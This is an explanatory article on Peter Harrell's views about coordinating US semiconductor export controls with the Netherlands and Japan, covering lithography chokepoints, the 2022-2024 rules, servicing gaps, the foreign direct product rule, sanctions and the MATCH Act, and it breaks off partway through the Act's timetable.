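# Peter Harrell on coordinating semiconductor export controls with the Netherlands and Japan

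## Why do US chip controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, and who is Peter Harrell?

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to other countries, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. American companies lead the world in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the others, including the ones China would find hardest to replace. The United States therefore sought help from the Dutch and Japanese governments, and both introduced their own controls in 2023.

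Peter Harrell, an American lawyer and former White House official, has publicly argued about how Washington should handle its allies in cases like this one. His fullest statement on the subject is *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which makes recommendations to Congress. The testimony is dated 16 May 2024, and the hearing took place on 23 May.

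### Harrell's career

Harrell worked on sanctions before he worked on export controls. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Peter Harrell Bio* (2024), he joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in 2009 and worked on Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's economic statecraft agenda. From 2012 to 2014 he was deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions. He then practised law from 2015 to early 2021, advising companies on matters including sanctions compliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Peter Harrell*.

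From January 2021 through 2022, Harrell was senior director for international economics at the White House, a joint post on the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. EXIM's *Peter Harrell*, a profile from the US Export-Import Bank, gives his title as special assistant to the president and senior director for international economics and competitiveness. In that role, he co-led President Biden's programme on supply chains, led negotiations with the European Union on data privacy, represented the White House on the committee that screens foreign investment, and worked on sanctions and export controls against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

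After leaving government, Harrell became a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, a Washington think tank that now lists him as a former member. Georgetown Law describes him as a visiting scholar at its Institute of International Economic Law, where he studies US trade law and the global trading order. It also lists him as host of the podcast *Security Economics*. He advises companies and investors on legal and geopolitical risk, though he told the Commission he was not speaking for any organisation.

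Harrell had testified to Congress before, most recently to the House Financial Services Committee in February 2023, but never to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He appeared alongside two export control lawyers, Giovanna Cinelli and Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. Harrell's role, in the Commission's *May 23 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024), was to address the broader question of how export controls fit within American foreign policy.

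### The machines and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, deposition tools lay down a thin film of material, and other tools coat it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern on the resist by shining light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern. Etching tools cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection tools look for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

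Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be, and chips for artificial intelligence need small features to fit enough transistors and use energy efficiently. The wavelength of the light matters most. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and place a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of about 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one pass. Immersion machines came into commercial use in the mid-2000s, but they still worry US officials because a factory can expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns to make finer features than a single exposure allows. This method is slow and expensive, but a country that can't buy EUV machines has reason to use it.

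So a ban on EUV machines alone would leave China another way to make advanced chips. For this reason, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US advisory body, recommended in 2021 that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move together towards refusing China both EUV and immersion machines. It wanted to limit China's production of chips at 16 nanometres and below, which it considered the most useful for AI.

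US chip controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan because companies there make much of the equipment used to produce chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners and the leading maker of immersion scanners. Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines, while Canon sells older types of lithography equipment. Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies tools that apply and develop the light-sensitive resist, as well as deposition and etching equipment. Among American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA in inspection.

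In early 2023, China had few domestic substitutes for Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. Its leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was selling machines that predated immersion lithography, and CSIS estimated that the chips its scanners could produce were more than fifteen years behind those made with Dutch and Japanese machines. The gap may have narrowed since, but it explains why American officials saw lithography as a chokepoint, a product that the target country needs and cannot readily make or buy elsewhere.

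American toolmakers hold chokepoints too, but controls on their tools also depend on allies, though less obviously. Dutch and Japanese rivals had mostly chosen not to compete in the categories that US companies dominate, since the research would cost billions of dollars and win them only a small share of the market. If the US bans sales to China, a rival that develops a substitute would have the whole Chinese market to itself, and could later use the profits and experience to challenge American firms elsewhere. Trade lawyers call this backfilling. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines alone, but might recover in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are rough guesses, and one year sounds optimistic for a new line of chip tools. Even if it took five years, though, American companies would have lost a large market for a fairly short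 delay to China.

### From Huawei to the whole of China

The first Trump administration began by restricting individual companies. In 2019 it put the telecommunications firm Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled items. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs these controls, expanded its foreign direct product rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the expanded rule applied US controls to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. BIS also added SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, to the Entity List. The Dutch government had stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019.

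Controls on named companies can be evaded by sending goods to a listed company through an unlisted one. A listed company can also sell off part of its business. Huawei sold Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly transferring research teams and technology with it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. Harrell gives much the same reason for the next step, saying that China's opacity and the scope for diversion within the country were making company-based controls increasingly hard to enforce.

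That step came on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration announced controls on China as a country. Part of the package dealt with finished chips, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how it stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI processors. But a ban on finished chips would mean little if Chinese factories could make equivalents, so the package also covered the means of production. It set three thresholds:

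- logic chips at 16 nanometres or below
- short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- long-term memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more

The rules divided equipment into two tiers. Eleven types of machine used only to make chips beyond those thresholds now needed a licence for any buyer in China. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned companies and decide case by case for factories whose owners were headquartered in trusted countries. Many more types of machine, which can make both old and new chips, needed a licence only if the receiving factory made advanced chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants therefore lost access to both kinds of machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose ones.

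Another provision restricted the help that US citizens and green card holders could give to Chinese chipmaking. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that the rules required companies to suspend some activities in China immediately unless they obtained exemptions.

### The January 2023 understanding and the allied rules

The United States acted alone for almost four months before it reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales* dates the deal to 27 January 2023. The three governments published no text, which the think tank CSIS attributed to a wish to give China less reason to retaliate. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was the better word, since details remained open. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the deal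 included limits on advanced lithography exports to China and a promise to prevent backfilling. CSIS inferred the rest of its account, including its view that the limits covered EUV and immersion machines.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could not rely on the existing international list to control immersion machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral regime for goods with both civilian and military uses, covers scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they fall outside that limit. The list also has a test based on the smallest feature a machine can print, but its formula does not account for repeated exposures, so it does not cover immersion machines either. Changing the list requires every member's consent, and Russia is a member. The remaining option was a plurilateral arrangement,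 in which a few supplier countries each write a national rule.

Japan acted first. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued new regulations on 23 May 2023, which took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover 23 types of equipment, most of them for steps other than lithography. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists eleven types for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exports to every destination need a licence, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* notes a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

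The Dutch government told its parliament of its plans on 8 March 2023, published the order on 30 June and put it into force on 1 September. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) lists the contents:

- lithography machines above a technical threshold
- the protective membranes for EUV photomasks, and the equipment that makes them
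- three kinds of deposition and crystal-growth equipment
- the related software and technology

The 2023 Dutch order required ASML to obtain a licence to export the immersion model NXT:2000i and its successors, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* (2023). It did not cover older immersion models, so it was somewhat narrower than CSIS had inferred. The order also applied to ASM, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition tools.

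Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China in its rules. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch measure "country-neutral" and justifies it on national security grounds. Both countries' rules require exporters to get a licence, so their effect depends on how officials decide each application, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Bits&Chips considered it no secret that the Dutch government would refuse licences for sales to Chinese customers. Chinese factories also had time to stockpile equipment in the months between the rules' announcement and their enforcement.

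The three countries have kept changing their rules. Washington widened its controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The Dutch tightened theirs in several steps (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*), yet in June 2025 a senior Commerce official was still complaining to Congress about backfilling. A year later, the Dutch trade minister went to Washington to raise concerns about the MATCH Act, a bill that could force allies to match US controls.

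### Harrell's part, and his position

No published account gives Harrell a role in designing the October 2022 controls or in the talks with the Netherlands and Japan. The Commission's biography describes his White House duties in some detail but mentions no export controls except those on Russia, and Georgetown's is similar. Other officials held posts more obviously connected to the controls. Ambrose calls Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, an architect of the controls, and Brookings (2022) introduced Tarun Chhabra that autumn as the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security. Harrell left the White House in 2022, before the January understanding. Given his job, he may well have seen drafts of the October rules, but he does not say so in his testimony. It seems safest to treat his views on allied diplomacy as those of an informed commentator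 who had worked alongside the people responsible, rather than those of a negotiator.

In May 2024 Harrell wrote that the chip controls had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy", with clear aims and a focus on products that China could not readily source at home. He thought Washington had been broadly successful in persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, though he acknowledged that the allies had not stopped their citizens from servicing machines already in China. He believes that most export controls need to be multilateral to be effective, but that the United States should not be afraid to act first if it is actively engaging its key allies and has a plausible strategy for getting them to follow.

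## Should Washington act before its allies do?

Even if most export controls need allies to work, Harrell thinks Washington can act first as long as it is actively working with its key allies and has a plausible strategy for bringing their rules into line. He told the Commission in May 2024 that allied governments may refuse to act for domestic political reasons until they see that the United States has acted. Washington then has to choose, at least for a while, between imposing its own control and having none.

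### Why allies might wait for Washington

Harrell's written testimony does not specify the domestic reasons. He came closer when answering a question in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). He described a country like Germany or Italy, where strong commercial interests favour the existing relationship with China and the public hears little about its downsides. Leaders there find it easy to tell Washington that domestic politics prevents them from acting.

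Allies may be easier to persuade once a US control is in place, because American companies are by then losing sales too. CSIS's 2023 paper on the deal gives two reasons for the timing of the October 2022 rules. The United States wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself, and it had to move quickly because Chinese chipmakers, expecting controls, were already buying equipment as fast as they could. Japan's decision to follow the United States still caused controversy in Tokyo, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*.

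Allies sometimes restrict exports without Washington acting first. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch in 2019 to keep EUV machines from China. No American company made these machines, so the United States had no sales of its own to give up first. The Dutch case does not contradict Harrell, who claims only that going first is sometimes necessary, but it does mean that someone who wants to go first should explain why persuasion alone would fail.

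Going first with a limited rule also fits Harrell's view that controls should start narrow and expand. He considers the repeated widening of the chip controls a strength, though one could also read it as a sign that officials drew the first version badly. Starting narrow lets officials learn where a rule works and close gaps as they find them. It also lowers the risk of unintended damage, which could be large given the size of China's economy.

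The drawback is that each round of controls helps Chinese companies anticipate the next. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies began a campaign to replace its American suppliers. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign, according to Allen's 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

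### Chips and aircraft

Harrell is much warier of going first in one industry, aerospace. He wants export controls to cover Chinese defence industries other than chips, especially aerospace, which he says still relies heavily on Western components and expertise. At the hearing he suggested re-examining what American and European companies do to help China develop high-end aircraft engines. But he accepts the old objection that, in many cases, if the allies will not follow, such controls would handicap American aerospace companies against their Western competitors and barely slow China.

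Harrell does not compare chipmaking and aerospace point by point, but his reasoning suggests a key difference. China depends on foreign suppliers in both industries, but in chipmaking it depended on the United States alone for some equipment. CSIS counted eleven types of advanced machine in the October 2022 rules for which no foreign substitute for US technology existed. Unilateral US controls on those machines would hurt China immediately. In aerospace, China depends on the West as a whole, so a buyer that Boeing has to turn away can go to Airbus.

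Allies were also more likely to agree to controls on chips than on aerospace. The companies best placed to undercut the chip controls were mainly in the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch government was already withholding EUV machines from China. In aerospace, Washington would have to persuade several European governments with large industries to protect. Acting first therefore seems to make sense when the American control can stay effective without allied support for about as long as the talks will take.

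Harrell thought the chances of allied agreement on aerospace controls might be improving. He had just returned from discussions in Europe, where he found policymakers "deeply disturbed" by revelations about Chinese support for Russia's defence industry. This could give European governments a security reason of their own to restrict sales to China, which they had lacked. He said it "potentially opens the door" and proposed serious talks with allies, but did not suggest that Washington should impose the controls first.

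### What China bought in the meantime

Harrell acknowledges that China can keep buying from allies while they decide. He cites trade data suggesting that Chinese chipmakers sped up their purchases in 2023, in the months before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect, and a Bloomberg report that China bought a near-record $40 billion of chipmaking equipment. That figure includes purchases outside the rush before the deadlines, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the stockpile. Huawei similarly stockpiled American chips before the 2020 restrictions, reportedly building a two-year reserve of the most important ones.

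Harrell expects the benefits of stockpiling to fade as companies run through their stockpiles. That is reasonable for chips, which manufacturers use up. But a lithography machine can keep printing wafers for many years with maintenance, so his argument is much weaker for equipment.

Harrell's remedy is to leave as little time as possible between signalling or announcing a control and enforcing it, as the United States and its allies did with Russia. This would have helped somewhat in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands each allowed about two months between publishing their rules and enforcing them. But the Japanese rules took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven. Most of that time was spent negotiating and drafting, which a shorter notice period would not have sped up.

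The talks themselves may be hard to speed up. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes the existing multilateral system as too slow for controls of this kind. Harrell told the Commission that bringing allies' laws into line could mean prodding a foreign government, including its legislature, over a couple of years. The Russian case looks like a poor model because the G7 governments were already threatening export controls in late 2021, before the invasion, and the war then gave all of them a reason to hurry.

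Governments could still negotiate in private and publish their rules together with immediate effect. That is hard if Washington goes first, because China can learn from the American rule which Dutch and Japanese machines Washington will try to stop next. Harrell's advice to act first is therefore hard to reconcile with his advice to give little warning, and he does not discuss the conflict in his testimony. He did recognise a similar one at the hearing, when the Commission's chairman asked about cutting Chinese companies off from the financial system. Harrell said that surprise puts the most pressure on a company, but that with large global firms Washington may have to move in steps to avoid wrecking its relations with allies.

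China's largest surge in lithography purchases came after the 2023 rules took effect. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, about 70 percent of the company's immersion sales worldwide, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), estimate that most of these belonged to an older series, which the 2023 Dutch order had left out. They date the wider Dutch controls to September 2024, almost two years after Washington acted. Shorter notice in 2023 would not have stopped these sales, because the Dutch government had not yet agreed to restrict the machines.

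### Servicing and backfilling

Immersion machines also need specialised maintenance roughly every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often provides it on site in China. The United States forbids its own citizens and companies to do this work at advanced Chinese factories, but Harrell conceded that the allies had not adopted the same restriction.

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the United States was urging its allies to stop servicing certain equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan*. Twenty months later McGuire told Congress that allies still largely did not restrict servicing, and that their companies kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. The dispute continued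 in November 2026, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called a US bill that would cut off servicing "disproportionate and unacceptable", according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, examined the five leading toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. China bought $38 billion of equipment from the five in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Because the three countries' rules did not match, foreign toolmakers could sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. Drawing on the same investigation, McGuire says that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from such customers more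 than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

Some of this growth is surely backfilling, since Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching. But no American company makes machines like ASML's scanners, so a large part of ASML's growth cannot have come from sales lost by American rivals. The three American toolmakers also sold over $20 billion of equipment in China in 2024, by McGuire's count, more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The tripling is therefore better evidence of gaps in the allied rules than of lost American business. Even so, in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, threatened unilateral action if the allies did not cooperate, van Gerven reports.

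The best chips China has made with the equipment have improved slowly. Allen said in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at the 7-nanometre generation for years, and McGuire puts China three generations behind the leading manufacturers, up from two in 2019.

The number of chips is more worrying for supporters of the controls. The American Enterprise Institute report estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) that Huawei wants for its AI processors in 2026. This estimate is of capacity, not finished chips. The same report puts China's current production at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led industry.

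CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market also rose, from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and credits the controls with pushing Chinese chipmakers towards domestic suppliers. Allen is sceptical of simple versions of this argument. He points out that China came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells without any US export controls, and he thinks the chip controls changed which tools China bought more than how many. The solar comparison is a reason for caution, but Chinese toolmakers had made little progress at home through 2021 despite years of state support, so the controls probably explain some of their gains since then.

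### The critics of going first

In February 2023, the trade lawyer Clete Willems told the House Financial Services Committee that the October 2022 rule had "many positive elements" but that Washington should have coordinated its release better with allies. He said Dutch and Japanese companies had reacted by suggesting that the rule would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm.

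Willems also warned, in testimony quoted in WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* (2023), that the reported January deal might be a "Pyrrhic victory" if it lacked key parts of the US rule. These were its limits on what individuals may do and on re-exports, and its catch-all for unlisted goods that would help make advanced chips.

Kevin Wolf, who testified alongside Harrell in May 2024, found that much of this had come true. No other country had copied the American restrictions on services or on unlisted goods for advanced chipmaking, Wolf (2024) wrote, and none had restricted sales to companies on the US Entity List. He expected the controls that the Dutch and Japanese shared to be quite effective, though they had only begun to bite in 2023 because of the grace periods. The unmatched American controls were "quickly becoming ineffective". Unilateral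 controls generally end this way, he argued, because they give companies a reason to develop the technology outside the United States. How soon depends on the technology: "Sometimes it's 20 years, sometimes it's two days", he told the Commission. (Wolf and Willems are partners at the same law firm, Akin, and Wolf advises many US companies, though he said he was not speaking for any client.)

Wolf accepts unilateral controls in some cases. He would have the United States act alone, as a matter of principle, against goods used for torture or mass surveillance, and also where a control is needed to protect soldiers. Another case is when the United States has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires the control. He also notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Washington control emerging technologies alone, but requires those controls to become multilateral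 within three years unless there is a good reason to keep them unilateral. He says officials who use this power should see a good chance that the relevant allies will soon follow, which is close to Harrell's second condition.

The two men differ more on how going first affects the allies. Harrell thinks it can push a reluctant government to act. Wolf reports that some people he has met at conferences abroad understand the American case but quietly raise no objection, because they expect their own companies to gain from controls that bind only American ones. If that attitude is common among officials, going first rewards allies for not adopting their own controls.

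Both effects are probably real. The Dutch and Japanese followed within a year on many of the machines, which they could add to their existing licensing lists. They have not followed on servicing in four years. Their companies profit from that work, and Wolf says that allied governments generally lack the legal authority for several of the broader American controls. Where they lack that authority, the United States cannot get them to follow just by acting first.

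Harrell's testimony contains a fair reply to much of the criticism. Willems's complaint about coordination is that Washington did too little of what Harrell's first condition requires, so it isn't an argument against ever going first. Harrell also expects early rules to have gaps and governments to keep closing them. Waiting would have had a drawback too, since Chinese factories could have spent most of 2023 stocking up on American machines as well as Dutch and Japanese ones. At the hearing, Harrell called the result "pretty multilateral", all things considered, and that seems right for the machines on the shared lists.

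The reply is much weaker on servicing, because Harrell sets no time limit. Washington could talk to its allies for years, with a strategy that always sounds plausible, while their engineers keep the machines running. By the three-year limit that Wolf cites, the servicing ban would have failed in October 2025, although that limit was not written for the ban. The MATCH Act would set a timetable for diplomacy, after which the United States would have to impose tighter controls alone. Harrell does not appear to have said publicly how long he would wait.

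## Can US law reach ASML and Tokyo Electron without their governments?

The United States can apply its own export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad when an ally doesn't follow its lead. It did this in 2020 to chips made for Huawei, and in late 2023 to some of ASML's older immersion machines. American technology is so common in chipmaking that US law could cover nearly every advanced tool from the Netherlands or Japan, though Washington has mostly exempted both countries.

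Harrell did not name the foreign direct product rule, the main legal basis for applying US export controls to ASML and Tokyo Electron, in his 2024 testimony. He also does not appear to have commented publicly on the MATCH Act, the bill that would use the rule against allies that don't align with US controls. He did warn against the US acting alone too often, and he proposed sanctions on foreign firms as another way to support the chip controls.

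### How a Dutch machine comes under US rules

Suppose ASML builds a DUV immersion machine in the Netherlands and ships it to a chip plant in China. The machine never enters the United States, and no American company sells it, but BIS can still claim jurisdiction because of what the machine contains or how it was made.

Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to most foreign-made goods going to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of the price. This content consists of US parts and software that would need a licence to go to China on their own. If a machine sold for $70 million and contained $10 million of such content (invented figures), the share would be about 14 percent, and US controls would not apply under this rule. But BIS can set a lower threshold for particular goods. If it sets the threshold at zero, a single controlled American part is enough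 to bring the machine under US controls.

The foreign direct product rule ignores the value of the parts. It dates from 1959, according to Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), and BIS has since written several versions for different goods and buyers. For a chipmaking machine, the exporter has to work through four questions:

1. Does the rule cover this type of machine?
2. Did its makers use certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from them?
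3. Is the machine going to a country or company that the rule targets?
4. Does the exporting country have an exemption?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is no, ASML needs a licence from BIS, whatever the Dutch government decides.

The chips inside a machine can settle the second question, even if the machine has many thousands of parts. Under a December 2024 rule for certain listed Chinese companies, a foreign machine meets this test if it contains a chip made with a tool that is itself a product of specified US technology, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024). An immersion machine needs chips to control its optics and moving parts. Since almost every modern chip factory uses tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, ASML would struggle to find chips that fall outside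 the rule.

Servicing is harder for US law to reach. BIS restricts what US citizens may do at advanced Chinese plants wherever they work, but Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that BIS cannot impose an equivalent rule on foreigners. BIS therefore has little authority over a Dutch engineer repairing a machine in Shanghai, unless the work involves parts, software or technology that US rules already cover.

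A foreign company that ignored BIS would risk fines and the loss of American supplies. That would be very costly for ASML, because it makes light sources in San Diego and sells machines to American chipmakers. Teter argues that the rule's expansion is increasingly in tension with international and domestic law, but thinks companies are unlikely to challenge it in court and win.

### From Huawei's chips to ASML's machines

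BIS's first version of the Huawei rule, issued in May 2020, was fairly narrow. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, it covered an item only if the item was Huawei's "brainchild" and its maker used listed US technology, software or production equipment. A factory could therefore still sell Huawei a standard chip from its catalogue. BIS closed that gap in August 2020 by dropping the requirement that Huawei had designed the item, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the following month, without Taiwan's government having to write its own rule.

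In October 2022 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips and supercomputer parts going to China, but not to foreign chipmaking machines. This left the Netherlands and Japan room to write their own controls, which they did in 2023.

BIS then used the de minimis rule to reach two immersion models that the 2023 Dutch order had left out, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for those going to Chinese plants that made the most advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. For most of the next year, ASML needed US permission for those sales. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models, and ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

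So US law did reach ASML without the Dutch government for a while, and the Dutch government then acted. It is hard to tell from outside how much the American rule influenced that decision. The rule also had a large gap, because ASML could still sell the same machines to Chinese plants that did not make such chips.

The US extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment on 2 December 2024, in a package that also added 140 companies to the Entity List, CSIS reports. One new version of the rule covered specified tools going anywhere in China, and another covered a wider range of items going to certain listed companies. Both exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Rhodium Group described the exemptions as conditional on partners adopting equivalent controls, and expected Japan and the Netherlands to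 tighten their rules quietly as a result.

Exemptions give Washington leverage over allies that refuse to match its controls. Before the rule, ASML could sell a machine if the Dutch government declined to control it. Without an exemption, ASML would now need an American licence anyway, and Dutch officials would have no say over the sale. A government that adopts matching controls at least keeps control of the licensing. Washington can withdraw an exemption by changing its own regulations, without a vote in The Hague or Tokyo.

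The threat works only if allies believe Washington will carry it out. The Dutch government announced controls on more measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025, six weeks after the American package. But neither the Netherlands nor Japan has stopped its companies from servicing Chinese plants, and both countries have kept their exemptions.

### Harrell's warning about American parts

Harrell's main objection to overusing unilateral controls applies to these rules, though he does not name them. In 2024 he wrote that acting "too unilaterally in too many export controls cases" risks giving foreign firms a reason to design products without US components. American companies would then lose market share, and future controls would be weaker because fewer foreign products would contain anything American.

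The incentive to remove American parts depends on where BIS sets the threshold for US content. At 25 percent, a foreign toolmaker over the limit can replace a few expensive parts and stop there. A zero threshold is much harder to meet because the toolmaker has to remove every controlled American part, but it also gives the company a reason to keep going until none is left.

For now, the chips inside the machines limit how far any toolmaker can reduce its reliance on US technology. Tokyo Electron could buy Japanese pumps or power supplies, and ASML can already buy lasers for its immersion machines from Japan's Gigaphoton, but neither could easily find advanced chips made without American tools. The risk therefore seems greater for American parts suppliers, who could lose business fairly soon, than for US jurisdiction, which would probably last for many years. Harrell gives no example of a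 toolmaker designing out US parts, and he objects to overuse of that jurisdiction rather than to any use of it.

### Harrell's alternative: sanctions

Harrell wants Washington to combine export controls with financial sanctions more closely. His model is Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed in December 2023. It let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that facilitated sales to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A bank that loses its dollar accounts in the United States can no longer serve many of its international customers, so it has good reason to turn away a few exporters to Russia. Such penalties on third-country firms are called secondary sanctions.

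Harrell suggested that an executive order or an act of Congress could similarly authorise sanctions on companies that sell high-end chips or chipmaking equipment to China from countries outside the US-backed controls, and on institutions that facilitate the sales. As evidence that the Russia order was having a useful effect, he noted that Chinese exports to Russia appeared to have fallen modestly in early 2024 after rising for most of 2023. The decline covered only a few months, and he acknowledged that many of the exports were continuing.

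Sanctions have a clear advantage over the foreign direct product rule because they don't depend on American content. A company could remove every US part from its machines and still lose access to the dollar. But sanctions create a similar long-term risk for the currency. Cinelli told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that digital currencies might weaken the dollar's position. Wolf supported using financial sanctions more often where export controls fail, but compared them to an antibiotic that loses its effect with overuse.

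It is also hard to imagine the United States imposing full sanctions on ASML, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC all need its machines, and American AI companies need the chips those companies make. The threat of sanctions is more believable against a bank, or a small supplier that the industry could do without.

Harrell does not explain how his proposal would treat partly aligned countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. He would target companies in countries that "do not participate" in the controls. Read literally, this would leave out ASML and Tokyo Electron, since their governments do participate, and the two companies could keep servicing machines that American firms may not service. The sanctions would then mainly deter companies in other countries from entering the market.

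Washington could instead define participation item by item, so that a Dutch company could be penalised wherever Dutch rules were looser than American ones. That would cover the existing gaps but threaten close allies with a much heavier penalty than a licence requirement. The literal reading fits better with the rest of Harrell's testimony, which treats the two countries as partners that the United States has largely won over. Under that reading, his proposal would do little about the main complaints in Washington since he testified.

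### Huawei and the cost to allies

Harrell raised a similar problem at the hearing when he discussed Huawei. People and companies on the Treasury's SDN list are cut off from the American financial system. Harrell said that adding Huawei to the list would hurt it much more than the existing limits on exports and investment. But listing Huawei could also make it difficult for European telecom operators to keep using the Huawei equipment already in their networks, and he gave Deutsche Telekom as an example of a company that would bear collateral costs.

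Harrell still wanted more pressure on Huawei. Later in the hearing, he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the restrictions had slowed the company for a couple of years, but that it was expanding globally again and had moved into new sectors such as cars. He favoured moving towards full blocking sanctions, or slightly weaker measures, with licences for foreign companies that still depended on Huawei's equipment.

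Cinelli replied that it depended on the objective. Listing Huawei would cut it off from finance and shipping and bring secondary sanctions. The United States would have to decide whether to accept the "ire" of its allies while it was trying to coordinate with them.

Licences would address part of her objection, because Deutsche Telekom would not have to tear out its network immediately. But the political offence would remain, because a German company would still need the US Treasury's permission to run a German phone system. Harrell seems to accept that offence in the case of Huawei, which he considers a major national security threat. He did not say whether he would accept it for chipmaking tools, where the US would be putting pressure on its allies' own companies.

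### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would turn the threat behind the exemptions into a legal deadline. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced it in April 2026 with two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, and another Republican, Jim Risch. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls a diplomatic agreement, helped by positive incentives, the best way to align controls. It then sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

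- **60 days:** the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and Chinese plants to be covered.
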